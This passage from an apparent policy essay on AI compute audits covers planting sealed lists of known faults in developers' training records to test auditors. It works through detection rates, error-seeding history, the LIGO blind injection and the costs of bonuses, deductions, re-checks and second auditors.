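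The auditor may also accuse an honest developer. At the 1.1% false-alarm rate that Su and colleagues measured in one of their tests, 270 honest segments would produce about three false alarms. The commissioning body can pay $30,000 to have those three segments repeated before anyone accuses the developer. The findings should stay secret until the body has revealed its list of planted faults, so that the public doesn't mistake a planted fault for evidence of fraud.

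### Why the list must be sealed in advance

Without a sealed list, a developer caught cheating could claim that the fault was planted, and a friendly commissioning body could support that claim. Publishing a hash of the list before the auditor starts prevents this because nobody can add an entry afterwards.

Physicists have used a paper version of this. LIGO, a US observatory that looks for gravitational waves (tiny distortions of space-time), let a few members secretly add fake signals to its data and record them in an envelope. In September 2010 the detectors picked up what looked like two merging stars or black holes. The scientists spent months analysing the signal, wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. They opened the envelope in March 2011 and learned that the signal was fake.

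The analysts had found the signal, but the envelope described a neutron star and a black hole, while the data had pointed to two black holes in a different part of the sky. The mismatch arose because the people who planted the signal had used outdated software with two bugs. An auditor could lose pay because of a mistake like this, so the body should keep an exact copy of each altered record as well as a description of the change.

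A sealed list of planted faults also can't rule out a fault that somebody planted without recording it. After LIGO detected its first real signal in September 2015, its scientists confirmed that nobody had injected a fake signal in the normal way. Evans (2015) then examined how somebody could have made a "rogue" injection, such as by replacing the data files or adding hardware. An AI audit has a better defence against unrecorded faults, because the developer's Merkle root commits it to the original records. If the auditor's copy of a faulty segment matches the root, the fault came from the developer. If the copy doesn't match and the segment isn't on the list, somebody changed the copy after the developer handed it over. For evidence without such a commitment, such as a chip count or an interview, the sealed list is the only protection.

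### What does a detection rate show?

An auditor that checks 90% of the segments properly and approves the rest without checking them has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of finding all 30 planted faults. Requiring a perfect score would therefore expose this auditor 96% of the time, but would also fail an auditor that catches 99% of faults in about 26% of its audits. If the pass mark allows one miss, the more reliable auditor passes 96% of the time and the less reliable one 18%.

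It takes more planted faults to measure an auditor's detection rate precisely than to identify a bad auditor. If an auditor finds 45 of 50 planted faults, the best estimate of its detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. If it finds 90 of 100, the interval runs from 82% to 95%. Even if it finds all 50 of 50, the interval extends down to 93%. A regulator that wants to compare audit firms would therefore have to combine the results of several audits.

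The exact rate makes little difference to what the audit can find. An auditor that skips a random tenth of 300 segments has in effect checked a random sample of 270. The table shows the auditor's chances of finding every planted fault and of exposing a developer that faked 1% of its segments, assuming that a proper re-run always reveals a fault.

| Share of segments handled properly | Finds all 10 planted faults | Finds all 30 planted faults | Exposes a developer that faked 1% |
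|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 95% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 93% |
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 | 78% |
| 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 26% |

Ten planted faults may be enough for a single audit, because they are almost certain to expose an auditor that does real harm by skipping half the work. An auditor that skips only a tenth is harder to catch, but it does little harm as long as it really picks the skipped segments at random.

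### Are planted faults as easy to find as real ones?

These calculations apply to real faults only if the auditor finds them as easily as planted ones. Software engineers have relied on the same assumption since the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with the idea of planting errors in a program to estimate how many real ones it contains. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by releasing marked ones into a lake.

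In Simon Fraser University's example, engineers plant 100 faults in a program, and testers find 73 of them along with 219 real ones. If the testers also find 73% of the real faults, the program had 219 / 0.73 = 300 real faults, so 81 remain. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate confidence limits for such estimates. But when a developer is honest, the auditor finds no real faults, and this method gives an estimate of zero whether the auditor found 10% of the planted faults or all of them. The audit report should therefore also state the share of planted faults the auditor found.

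The 1977 report already expressed doubt that all errors are equally easy to find. It cites a general impression among programmers that anyone will find some errors quickly, while others stay hidden no matter who searches. If so, testers find mostly easy errors, and the estimate leaves out many of the hard ones.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumption on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same task. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Planted and real errors were roughly comparable in difficulty, but both groups ranged from easy to very hard. Occasionally a planted error corrected a real one. An altered record could hide a real fault in the same way, which is another reason for the auditor to re-run the original versions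 in step 6.

How well planted faults imitate real ones also depends on who or what makes them. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* compared four tools that plant faults in software automatically. Depending on the tool, 10% to 76% of the real faults in a standard collection had a planted counterpart that behaved similarly. Planted faults whose code resembled that of real faults didn't necessarily behave like them.

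The assumption that an audit catches real faults as often as planted ones is fairly safe for re-execution, because a computer compares the weights. It is much less safe for the parts of an audit that people do, because a developer that wants to hide something will hide it better than a routine planted fault is hidden. Scores on planted faults also don't measure how well an audit detects what re-execution can't reveal, such as a run on undeclared chips.

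### Bonuses, re-checks or a second auditor?

By the same calculation as for TrueBit's jackpot, the bonus for finding a planted fault must be at least $10,000 / 0.1 = $100,000. Rahman's contract also pays for correct reports that nothing is wrong, so that the auditor can't simply report every segment as faulty. With these numbers, the auditor would receive about $11,100 for each unaltered segment it correctly passes, $100,000 for each altered one it correctly reports, and nothing for a wrong report:

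| What the auditor does | Average pay per segment | Cost per segment | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-runs the segment | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Passes it without looking | $10,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Reports a fault without looking | $10,000 | 0 | $10,000 |

Slightly higher payments make the re-run the best choice, but the 300 segments then cost $6 million, twice as much as the re-runs themselves.

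The commissioning body can avoid the extra $3 million by putting the auditor's fee at risk. It pays a flat $3 million and takes back $100,000 for each planted fault the auditor misses and about $11,100 for each false accusation. An auditor that skips a segment saves $10,000 but loses at least that much on average, while one that does all the work keeps the whole fee. An auditor that missed every planted fault would have to return its entire fee. The FRONTIER Act bans result-based pay, so the commissioning body, rather than the developer, would probably have to hire the auditor.

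One alternative is to pay the auditor a flat fee and have a second firm repeat 30 of the 300 segments, chosen at random, so the body can compare the two firms' weights. Another is to have two auditors each re-run the whole sample. The next table assumes that secure access for a second firm, or for the people who plant the faults, costs $500,000, and it leaves out profit.

| Method | Re-runs | Bonuses | Secure access | Total |
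|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults with bonuses | $3.3 million | $3 million | $0.5 million | $6.8 million |
| Planted faults with deductions | $3.3 million | 0 | $0.5 million | $3.8 million |
| Flat fee with 30 re-checks | $3.3 million | 0 | $0.5 million | $3.8 million |
| Two auditors, same sample | $6 million | 0 | $0.5 million | $6.5 million |

Using planted faults with deductions costs the same as using random re-checks, because each adds 30 re-runs. Re-checks are simpler, have worked in Gujarat as part of a package of measures, and can uncover real cheating that the first auditor hid. But if only three of the 300 segments were fake and a captured auditor had passed all three, 30 re-checks would have only a 27% chance of including at least one of them.

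A second full audit would expose all three if the second auditor was honest and diligent, so it is the best choice when the main worry is a captured auditor and a small but important lie. It is also the obvious choice for inference, where re-running a request costs very little. Having a second auditor re-run 3,200 requests at ten cents each adds only $320 to the computing bill, and nearly all the money goes on secure access whichever method the body chooses.

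Two auditors can also estimate how many faults they both missed, without anyone planting any. In an example from the 1977 report, one tester finds 20 errors, another finds 25, and six are on both lists, which gives an estimate of 20 × 25 / 6 ≈ 83 errors in total. Five shared errors would give an estimate of 100, and four would give 125, so small samples give very rough answers. Cook points out that the formula gives no estimate if the lists have nothing in common, which always happens when the developer is honest and there are no errors.

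Planted faults save the most money when the work is expensive to repeat and doesn't produce numbers that can be compared. Suppose reading a developer's training code takes $1 million of expert time. A second reading would cost another $1 million, and if both readers reported nothing wrong, the body still wouldn't know whether either had read the code carefully. Engineers might be able to plant ten faults in a copy of the code for $50,000, and the body could then count how many the readers reported. Planted faults may also be the only option if a developer refuses to let a second firm see its secrets, or if no second firm is qualified.
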